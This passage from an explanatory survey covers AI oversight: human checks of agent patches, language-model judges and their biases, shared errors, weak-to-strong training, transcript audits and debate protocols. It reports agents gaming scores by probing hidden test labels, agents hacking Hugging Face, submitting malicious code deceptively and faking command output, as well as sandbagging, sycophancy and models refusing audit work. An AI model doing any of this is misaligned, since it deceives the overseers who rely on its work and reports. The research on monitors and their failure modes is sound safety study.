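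This suggests that the librarian should write down what a correct patch would do, and ideally run the test, before reading the agent's explanation. A quick guess probably isn't enough, because everyone in the main experiment recorded a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and the answer still influenced them.

### Questioning the agent

The librarian could also question the agent. Participants beat GPT-3.5 in 72 cases, and in 40 of these they did so by drawing out contradictions, combining what they learned from different questions, or both. Questioning works best on an agent that contradicts itself. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models tend to carry a mistake consistently through a whole solution, so questioning is likely to work less well as agents improve.

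Asking more questions is not a reliable sign of better checking either. In *Confirmation Bias*, a conference version of the same research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations behind Bowman and colleagues' encouraging results. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and people did best when they sent none. Participants may have asked more about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's answer otherwise. This strategy beats both the person alone and the model alone without anyone catching an error, but it stops working when the model knows everything the person knows. The timed story questions showed no such pattern.

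Challenging an agent can even make it abandon a right answer. In the experiments in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, the model treated a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong. If the librarian asks "Are you sure?" and the agent changes its patch, the librarian has learned little about the first patch, because the agent might have corrected a real mistake or just deferred to her.

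In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what would make questioning trustworthy. The claim under review has to stay fixed, and the overseer can count an exchange as evidence only if it includes a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing, however cleverly the model answers. Clarifying questions may help the overseer decide where to look, but they don't count as evidence.

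Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes. The probability that a false claim passes one check is then at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

and the probability that it passes *n* checks in a row is at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. The overseer rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once $\bar{q}^{\,n}$ has fallen to a limit fixed in advance. A true claim gets through with probability at least $(ac)^n$, where *a* is the lowest probability that the model supplies what the check needs. If a check exposes a false claim 80% of the time and the person carries it out correctly 95% of the time, then $\bar{q}$ is 0.24, and three passes bring the risk of false acceptance down to 1.4%. With a model that always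 answers adequately, a true claim would survive all three with a probability of at least 86%. Further checks reduce the first risk but give a true claim more chances to fail.

The formula requires many more checks when an error could be in only one of many places. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. For each check, the organiser draws one requirement at random and compares the entries with the original records. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1% chance of hitting it. With *c* at 0.9 and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a single failure about 1% of the time, provided the organiser's mistakes on the two passes are independent. Random checks therefore save work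 only if a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks.

The librarian could use this method to check that the agent's timetable for the summer reading scheme has no double bookings, but not that children will enjoy the scheme. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude creative work, contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every input. They also assume values for human reliability and ran simulations only with language models in both roles, so nobody yet knows whether people can carry out such checks as reliably as the guarantees require.

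### What a written critique adds and costs

A person who does not know where to look for faults may do better with a list of suspected ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, both in ordinary summaries and in deliberately misleading ones written by people. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. The measurements also suggested that even large models may detect faults that they leave out of their critiques.

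The drawback of using a critic is false alarms, such as the nonexistent bugs that the code critics of McAleese and colleagues reported. Suppose the library receives 100 patches, 20 of them faulty, and the librarian alone would catch 14 of the 20. A critic flags 16 of the faulty patches, including four that the librarian would have missed, and about 24 of the 80 sound ones. If each complaint takes five minutes to check, the librarian spends 200 minutes to catch four more faults, and 120 of those minutes go to sound patches. The extra checking is worthwhile if a fault stops hundreds of notices, but not if it misaligns a heading. If the librarian gets tired and believes a quarter of the false complaints, the library also rejects six sound patches.

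Other kinds of help can backfire too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A critique is safer only where each complaint is specific enough for the librarian to test. Otherwise, the librarian must again trust an AI system's word.

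### Human time

An overseer who can check any single item may not have time to check them all. Suppose the agent returns 60 patches a week and each takes ten minutes to test properly. Testing them all would take ten hours, but the librarian has only four, enough for 24 patches. If the library installs the other 36 unread and the agent gets one patch in five wrong, about seven faulty patches go in every week, however skilled the librarian is. If the librarian spreads the four hours evenly instead, each patch gets four minutes, which puts the librarian in much the same position as the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The library could also hold back the 36 patches, but then it could use only as much of the agent's work as the librarian has time to review. Checking a random sample would show how often the agent fails, but not which of the unread patches are faulty.

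Agents that act continuously make the problem much worse. In the snapshot of OpenAI's Codex described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions went to a reviewing model. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 24 hours. Language models can read that many, which is a reason to use them as overseers even where a person would judge each action better.

Good checking is also expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research, or $840 for each person who completed all 48. In training, an agent may produce far more work than any group of people could read, so in RLHF the reward usually comes from the reward model, which can make mistakes that a person would not.

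In the model of human effort that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use, spreading a fixed amount of effort over more checks makes each one less reliable. Small checks are therefore worthwhile only if each is enough easier than a full review to outweigh the reduced effort. The same paper also mentions experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

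### When a human alone is enough

A human alone is enough if they can check the agent's work against something the agent did not write, such as a test result, an original record or their own solution, and have time to do so for every item that matters. The patch for the overdue notices meets the first requirement because the librarian knows how many notices should come out. The reading scheme may also qualify, because the librarian has years of experience with local children and can judge much of the plan without relying on the agent's account of it. A patch to the library's login page does not qualify, because the librarian can check that it lets members in but not that it keeps intruders out.

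The person's measured false acceptance rate also has to be low enough for the stakes. If the library limits the agent to the 24 patches a week that the librarian can test, one in five is faulty, and the librarian accepts 10% of those, about one faulty patch gets through every two weeks. If noticing and repairing it takes an hour, even a second AI system that caught every fault the librarian missed would save only about half an hour a week, so it would be worth adding only if it took less of the library's time than that. If a single faulty patch could expose members' addresses, the same error rate would be too high.

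## Relying on a language-model overseer alone

The librarian has time to test 24 of the agent's 60 weekly patches. A language model can read all 60 in minutes and, unlike the librarian, can follow the code. If the library installs whatever the model approves, the model is the overseer, and every patch it wrongly accepts goes into use.

### Setting up the overseer

Someone first has to write the overseer's instructions, which may ask for an overall judgment or contain a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. For the overdue notices, a rubric might require that every member with an address gets exactly one notice, that one member's missing address doesn't affect anyone else, and that the patch changes nothing outside the notice program. First drafts tend to leave things out. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against trusting such prompts until they have been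 revised against human experts' verdicts.

The overseer also needs the work itself and whatever else a careful reviewer would want, such as the rest of the program and test results. It is usually better to leave out the agent's own explanation, because including it turns direct oversight into consultancy.

The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for the reasoning first, because this makes the verdict depend less on superficial cues. For the library patch, the model could trace the loop step by step and see that it stops too early. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests allowing the answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. The library could pass patches marked "Unknown" to the librarian.

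The last step is to sample several verdicts and combine them, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight votes per solution. This only removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a model accepts 30% of faulty patches. If each faulty patch has a 30% chance of approval every time the model reads it, a majority of five votes cuts the false acceptance rate to

$$\binom{5}{3}0.3^3\,0.7^2+\binom{5}{4}0.3^4\,0.7+0.3^5 \approx 16\%$$

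If the model instead approves the same three faulty patches in ten on every reading, five votes leave the rate at 30%.

Anthropic introduced this kind of oversight into training in 2022, under the name Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model criticised and revised its own replies using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgments of which reply was less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. The researchers named the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

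### Price, speed and consistency

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $5 per million input tokens. If a patch and its surrounding program come to 5,000 tokens, one reading costs 2.5 cents and eight cost 20 cents, plus a smaller amount for the written verdicts. By comparison, Recchia and colleagues paid people $17.50 to research one question.

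An overseer can also be a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found these models 37 times cheaper than current language-model judges and more consistent, but easier to mislead. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

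The more consistent an overseer is, the better its measured error rate predicts its errors on later verdicts. A language model doesn't get tired, but its consistency depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

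Developers can also let a model that they have already tested and released judge its successor. They know the older model's habits but have little experience with the new one. Elasky and colleagues, for example, paired Opus 4.5 as overseer with Opus 4.6 as agent. The two were 32 points apart on their puzzles, so the capability gap can be large even between consecutive generations. Two generations from one developer also probably share much of their training, which affects the mistakes they make.

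### Position, length and style

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of the order they appear in. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this position bias would choose the answer shown first half the time. The table shows how far six of their judges were from one half. It also gives each judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for correctness, where guessing would score about 50%.

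| Judge | Released | Position bias | Right on JudgeBench | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 64.5% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 80.4% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 | 66.7% | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 81.2% | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 | 96.4% | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 95.6% | $5.00 |

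Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. It and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, so getting the same verdict from either on a second run would have been no evidence that the verdict was right. But when Lukassen and colleagues tested five newer language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts.

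Position bias is also easy to remove. The overseer judges each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Position bias doesn't arise when the overseer accepts or rejects a single patch, because there is no second answer to compare.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five chose it in at least 88% of pairs. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found that some strongly favoured a wordier version of the same reply.

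Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method. In ordinary answers, extra length often brings extra content, so a judge that rewards content and marks down padding could show no overall correlation with length. Lukassen and colleagues instead varied length directly by adding filler to one of two answers. When they padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 models showed a bias, meaning that padding changed at least five more verdicts per hundred than sending the same prompt twice did. Some of these changes are defensible, because padding does make an answer worse to read, but the models had instructions to ignore length. Both answers in this test were also correct, and the better one was only clearer, so the result shows that length can sway a verdict on quality, but not that padding would get a faulty patch accepted.

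A model may also favour its own outputs over those of other models, a tendency known as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) considers it particularly worrying because it can directly compromise an evaluation. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the more convincing studies use outputs that people rate as equally good. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work that found the preference even then. In *Judging the Judges*, however, preferences varied from model to model and didn't always favour the judge's own family. The library could avoid most of the risk by choosing an overseer from a different developer than its coding agent, if it has tested that overseer too.

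A judge's good result on one kind of work doesn't guarantee a good result on another. On MT-Bench, a set of chat replies that people had compared, all 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues agreed with the human choice 79% to 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, their scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Errors the overseer shares with the agent

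An overseer that ignores position, length and authorship can still approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how similar different models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for accuracy. Even with that correction, models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

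Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Matching wrong answers were more common if both models were accurate overall, came from the same developer or were built on the same base model. Using models from different developers makes these matches less common, but it does not make the models' errors independent.

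This problem can arise even when the agent is weaker than its overseer, because the capability gap measures only how many mistakes each model makes, not how many they share. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong and the overseer gets 15 wrong. The overseer solves each task itself and accepts the agent's answer if the two match, which is roughly how Zhou and colleagues saw overseers behave. If the overseer gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 12 tasks, it approves 12 of the agent's 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 30%, despite being 25 percentage points more accurate than the agent. If the mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on only about six tasks, and the overseer would reject the agent's answer on some of those six because their wrong answers would differ.

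A more skilled overseer catches the mistakes an agent makes through lack of skill. It doesn't catch those caused by a fact missing from the task description, and it may not catch those caused by a misconception common in the text both models learned from. If a library allows three days' grace before it counts a book as overdue, but nobody has written this down, a weak agent and a much stronger overseer will both treat a book as overdue the day after its due date, a mistake the librarian would notice at once.

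*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a typed decision model from a different vendor, even when set to reason at length. The study lists literal reading of the rubric, unstated conventions and similar training among the possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

How much the overseer's mistakes overlap with the agent's depends on what makes the agent weak. The favourable case is a leading model overseeing a small, error-prone one, because accurate models are the most similar to each other and the small model makes many mistakes that the large one does not. Two leading models with nearly equal scores have a small capability gap, but their mistakes are likely to overlap most. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that strong solvers were especially likely to accept wrong answers from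 their own model family.

Adding overseers helps less than one would expect because they can make the same mistakes. If three overseers each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers pass all three. If they make identical mistakes, 20% do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors that judge models share and found that these can make a consensus look stronger than it is. More accurate judges were not necessarily more independent. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated.

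### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If the agent is more capable than its overseer, the overseer's mistakes don't always limit what the agent can learn. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, for example GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The strong models were often more accurate than the labels they had learned from, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization.

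Weak supervision works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. For example, a small model might sort 1,000 messages to a library into complaints and questions and get a fifth of them wrong. A larger model that already has a good idea of what a complaint is then learns from these labels. If the errors are random, the easiest pattern for it to learn is the real difference between complaints and questions, and it will correctly classify many messages that the small model got wrong. But if the small model labels every polite complaint as a question, the larger model can learn that pattern too.

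The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$PGR = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The result is the strong model's score after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is its score after training on the ground truth. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the result is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

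PGR is of little use for weakly capable agents and becomes relevant once the agent has overtaken its overseer. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, one point of random variation changes PGR by 0.5, and if the supervisor is above the ceiling, there is no gap to recover.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an attempt to automate research on this problem. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace and a different starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.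 After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached 0.97.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and so tune their methods to the test. Results on new data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code.

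The one attempt to use the work at production scale failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and corrects the labels. On production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. The researchers suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of doing it. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account reports a PGR of 0.78 for it, so the best method may still be untried at that scale.

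The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor altogether. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that automated research needs evaluations that agents cannot tamper with and people to inspect both the results and the methods.

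### Reading transcripts at METR

Sometimes the work is too long for any person to read. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

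The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. The model explained each passage it found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents wrote reports on the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

The investigators could check some of the work against outside facts. The agents had estimated when each action took place, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the true times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators had an agent trace 100 random messages back to whoever wrote them. It found the exact action for 93.

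Judgments about meaning were harder to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and passages were hard to interpret out of context. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which an agent had faked the output of its own commands found 96 but missed several that the investigators knew of.

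The readers also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the first reader did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Some of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and METR could not rule out that its readers had lied, although it saw no specific case of lying.

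METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured language models' error rates on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the transcripts.

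Hall and Thompson conclude that such readers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching every case. A worked example shows why. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, the reader flags 80 of them along with 495 harmless ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real, and 20 cases go unnoticed. But its known error rates make it possible to work back from the share it flags, 5.75%, to the true share:

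$$\frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0575-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 1\%$$

The estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the false alarm rate were really 4%, the same 5.75% would imply that 2.3% of the transcripts contain sandbagging.

### When a model alone is enough

A language model can oversee the notice patches alone if it can run the program, if the rubric includes the librarian's unwritten conventions, and if the model's false acceptance rate on this agent's patches is low enough given the damage a bad patch would do. The agent should not be trained on the verdicts, because that risks reward hacking. It also helps if bad patches are easy to notice and undo.

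A person still has to audit some of the work, since the overseer cannot catch errors it shares with the agent. The librarian should test a random sample of the patches the overseer accepted, and test each one before reading the overseer's reasoning or the agent's explanation. If she tests *n* patches and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that the share of faulty patches among those accepted is below roughly 3/*n*. She needs 59 patches to rule out a rate of 5% and 299 to rule out 1%. If she misses one fault in ten, the 59 rises to 66. Testing 66 patches would take just under three weeks at 24 a week, and she would have to start again whenever the library replaced the agent or the overseer.

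These numbers barely depend on how much the agent produces. An audit of 299 patches supports the same conclusion about 3,000 accepted patches as about 3 million, so the human share of the work shrinks as the volume grows. When a single error does little harm, this is the strongest practical argument for combining a model overseer with human audits.

The same arithmetic makes relying on a language-model overseer alone hard to justify where a single error would do great harm. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 accepted patches opens the members' database to intruders, the library would have to audit about 30,000 patches, using auditors who could recognise such a flaw, and find none.

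## How a debate works and what it asks of the overseer

A random audit finds rare faults slowly, because nearly every patch the librarian opens is sound. In a debate, a second AI system earns a reward for pointing out the fault, so the overseer can check the disputed part instead of the whole patch.

### The order of play

The version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
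2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The overseer reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each debater receives a reward, and the two rewards always add up to the same total.

The constant total matters because debaters that could both score well might agree on a plausible falsehood, leaving the overseer nothing to check. Irving and colleagues saw this danger when they considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. They intend debates mainly for training. Once trained, a system can state its answer and stop after step 2.

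Debaters choose their own answers in this version, so neither has to defend a lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, which lets them measure how often a false answer wins. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), for example, one language model had to accuse the real culprit in a detective story and another had to accuse an innocent suspect.

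A debate can be about two rival answers or about a single answer. Having each debater defend a different answer suits a multiple-choice question. For the library patch, it is better to have one debater propose the patch and the other criticize it, because the critic can show that the patch is faulty without writing a better one.

Debates also differ in whether the debaters may answer each other. Liu and colleagues gave each side three speeches: the facts, the argument, and a rebuttal that could not introduce new evidence. Rebuttals may add little in practice. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about Elasky and colleagues' experiments, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing rebuttals barely changed the judges' scores. In the theory of debate, however, the later turns matter most because they narrow the dispute.

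### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story because the opponent can expose it by refuting any one part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code review. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls outside software, and the proposer cites that software's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The overseer can now settle the debate by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

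This requires the overseer to judge the debate by its last disputed point, which may not come naturally. In a debating contest, a speaker loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but here a debater can ignore nine of the opponent's arguments and win by refuting the tenth. Irving and colleagues worry that an overseer may still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has exposed a weaker one as misleading.

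The overseer also needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. For example, no debate can settle whether a coin landed heads if the overseer has no evidence of how it landed. And the debaters have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues address this by having a system debate a copy of itself.

### Finding one wrong step in 1,024

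Suppose the library's agent adds up 1,024 unpaid fines. At step 700 it adds $4.50 instead of the recorded $0.45, so its total is $4.05 too high. A critic has added up the fines itself and disputes the total.

In each round, the proposer states its running total at the middle of the disputed range. If the critic rejects that figure, the dispute moves to the first half of the range. If the critic accepts it, the error must be in the second half.

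| Round | Running total after step | Critic's response | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | rejects | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 |

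The debaters now agree on the total after step 699 and disagree on the total after step 700. The librarian looks up one fine, does one addition and rules for the critic. Each round halves the range, so a calculation of *n* steps takes about log₂ *n* rounds, or 20 for a million steps.

Lying doesn't help either side against an honest opponent that knows the true running totals. If a proposer's final total is wrong, at least one half will contain a false step, whatever midpoint it states. A critic that disputes a correct total will end up at a step where the record supports the proposer.

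The method needs a calculation that comes out the same way every time. If the agent simulated next year's borrowing with random events, a dishonest proposer could choose a series of events that are each plausible but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues had no general solution for this case.

### What debate can reach in theory

The 2018 paper compares debate with direct judging by replacing the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a program judges a single answer and its supporting evidence, it can handle the questions in the class NP, where a "yes" has evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku.

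With debate, the same program can handle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The extra reach comes from the alternating turns. If *H* is the overseer's verdict on question *q* after statements *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the first debater can win when

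$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_n)=1$$

In words, the first debater has an opening statement, *x*₁, after which it can answer whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the overseer says yes. In direct judging, the overseer decides after *x*₁ alone.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the overseer applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies, and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

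"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The overseer was an image-recognition network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
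| Debate, liar may change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must commit to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last two rows show how often the honest debater won. It did much better when the liar had to commit, because a liar that has claimed an 8 can't switch to a 9 when a pixel contradicts the 8. The debaters searched for the best pixels with full access to the overseer rather than learning to argue, and they could not lie about what a pixel showed. So the experiment supports the claim when debaters only choose evidence, but it doesn't test misleading language.

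### How little the overseer has to read

The ten rounds in the fines example can be compressed into one. The proposer writes down all 1,024 running totals, and the critic points to the first bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this idea to work out how much of a debate the overseer must inspect. They represent a calculation as a circuit of *m* gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The overseer reads the critic's pointer, the output of the gate it names and that gate's two inputs, which comes to

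$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. A circuit of 1,024 gates needs 13 bits, and one with a trillion gates needs about 43. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, no debate can do with fewer than log₂ *n*. The paper puts the cost for a million-bit input at around 20.

Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and an overseer that never errs. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because the librarian can check one addition in seconds but might need an afternoon to decide whether one activity in the summer reading scheme suits eight-year-olds. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would show the same reduction.

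### When neither debater can find the error

The critic in the fines example had the correct running totals. Suppose it can tell only that the final total is wrong, because that total doesn't match the sum of the members' individual balances. In each round it has to guess which half contains the error, so it reaches step 700 in only one debate out of 1,024. In the others it challenges a correct step and loses.

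*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Such an obfuscated argument looks much like an honest one because almost every step the overseer might check is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have smaller factors that nobody has found. A liar can pick a number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of the two claims is false, but a debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain why the factors are hard to find. They saw no similar explanation that would expose the trick in the physics debates.

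Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two unfinished ones already had around 30 claims each, and the debaters' largest disagreement on any single claim was about 100% against 96%. If 30 claims each have an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 29%. An overseer who can't tell 96% from near certainty therefore can't tell a sound argument from one that is probably wrong.

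Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would probably turn up a flaw if the argument were wrong. Short arguments meet this condition, as do arguments that stay correct unless they have many flaws. They add that a complicated debate is unnecessary when there is enough computation to check every step, because both debaters can write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human can check them.

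### Protocols that deal with obfuscation

In doubly-efficient debate, a debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so the opponent can look for a false one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. For example, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences from a legal contract of any length. The results also cover human judgments that vary at random.

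The drawback is the length of the written argument. For the library patch, the proposer would have to explain every line in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. For harder problems, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate, described in the 2025 paper with the code-review example, avoids writing everything out. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because if the prover has hidden an error that neither can locate, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably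 show that any one of them is wrong.

This also defeats some correct arguments. The prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The protocol rejects any claim that lacks a stable argument, even a true one, to avoid accepting false claims. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

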